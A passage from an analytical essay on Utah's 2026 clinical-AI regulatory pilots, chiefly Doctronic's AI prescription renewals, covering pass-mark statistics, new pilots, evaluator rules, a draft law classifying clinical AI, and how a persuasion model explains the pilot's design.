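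The first mark allows four disagreements in 250. If cases are independent, an AI with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 97% would pass 13% of the time. The better system is therefore about seven times as likely to pass. This makes a pass useful evidence about agreement, but it doesn't show whether the AI failed to ask relevant questions.

By the summer, the state had also started an independent review of the Doctronic pilot, including a check of the data that the company reports. An outside team brought in by the state had already attacked the system and found possible vulnerabilities, though the Office judged that existing safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary users.

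On 5 October, Utah announced three more pilots and a group of outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will treat mild and moderate acne, and Expect Fitness will plan physical therapy for pelvic health. The state also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report back (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

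Evaluators approved by the Office will now vet every new proposal. For pilots that diagnose and treat patients, the Office's FAQ describes a first stage in which two independent physicians review every prescription. To advance, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement and never miss a condition that requires it to hand the case to a human. Auditors will later examine decision logs with patients' identities removed, so they can check the company's figures but can't ask patients what the AI overlooked.

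Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The FAQ says that the Office would have to decide on any extension, and records no decision.

In November, the Office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts clinical AI by what happens before a clinician decides. An "assistive" system takes clinical action only after a clinician decides, a "directive" one acts under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the action, and an "integrated autonomous" one treats patients without meaningful review. Doctronic's three phases seem to roughly match these classes, so evidence from the pilot may shape permanent oversight terms.

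### How well the persuasion model fits

The basic situation matches the theory. A company that wants permission wrote most of the pilot's design, the design is visible, the company has to report refusals as well as approvals, and the results help to decide whether the state moves from checked to unchecked use. A bad result also does the company little harm, because missing a benchmark stops the AI from advancing but doesn't by itself end the pilot. In the triage example, a developer whose regulator already allowed checked use preferred a pilot with this feature.

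The model's assumption of commitment, that neither side can change what the pilot measures once it has started, fits Utah's pilot badly. The Office can amend the design or end the pilot at any time, and it has already changed the drug list and the rule for leaving the first phase. It also sensibly agreed with Doctronic to concentrate on safety data at first, although in January the Utah Department of Commerce had said in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that the pilot was also tracking costs and whether patients kept taking their medicines.

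The assumption of a shared prior is also doubtful, because Doctronic had handled more than 14 million chats before it applied and very likely knew more than the state about its AI's weaknesses. Because the agreement had no pass mark, it is impossible to tell whether Doctronic aimed for a result that would only just persuade the state. Besides approving safe products and refusing unsafe ones, the state also wants to learn which of its rules to change, and a pilot can help with that even if Doctronic never gets permission to work unchecked.

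None of this shows why Doctronic designed the pilot as it did. A company might start with common drugs, leave out injectables and use its own physicians as reviewers solely to win approval. It might also make those choices mostly for patients' sake, because the first two reduce the risk of harm and the third is the quickest way to have a doctor check every prescription. Whatever the company's motives, the reviewers need access to information that the AI didn't collect.
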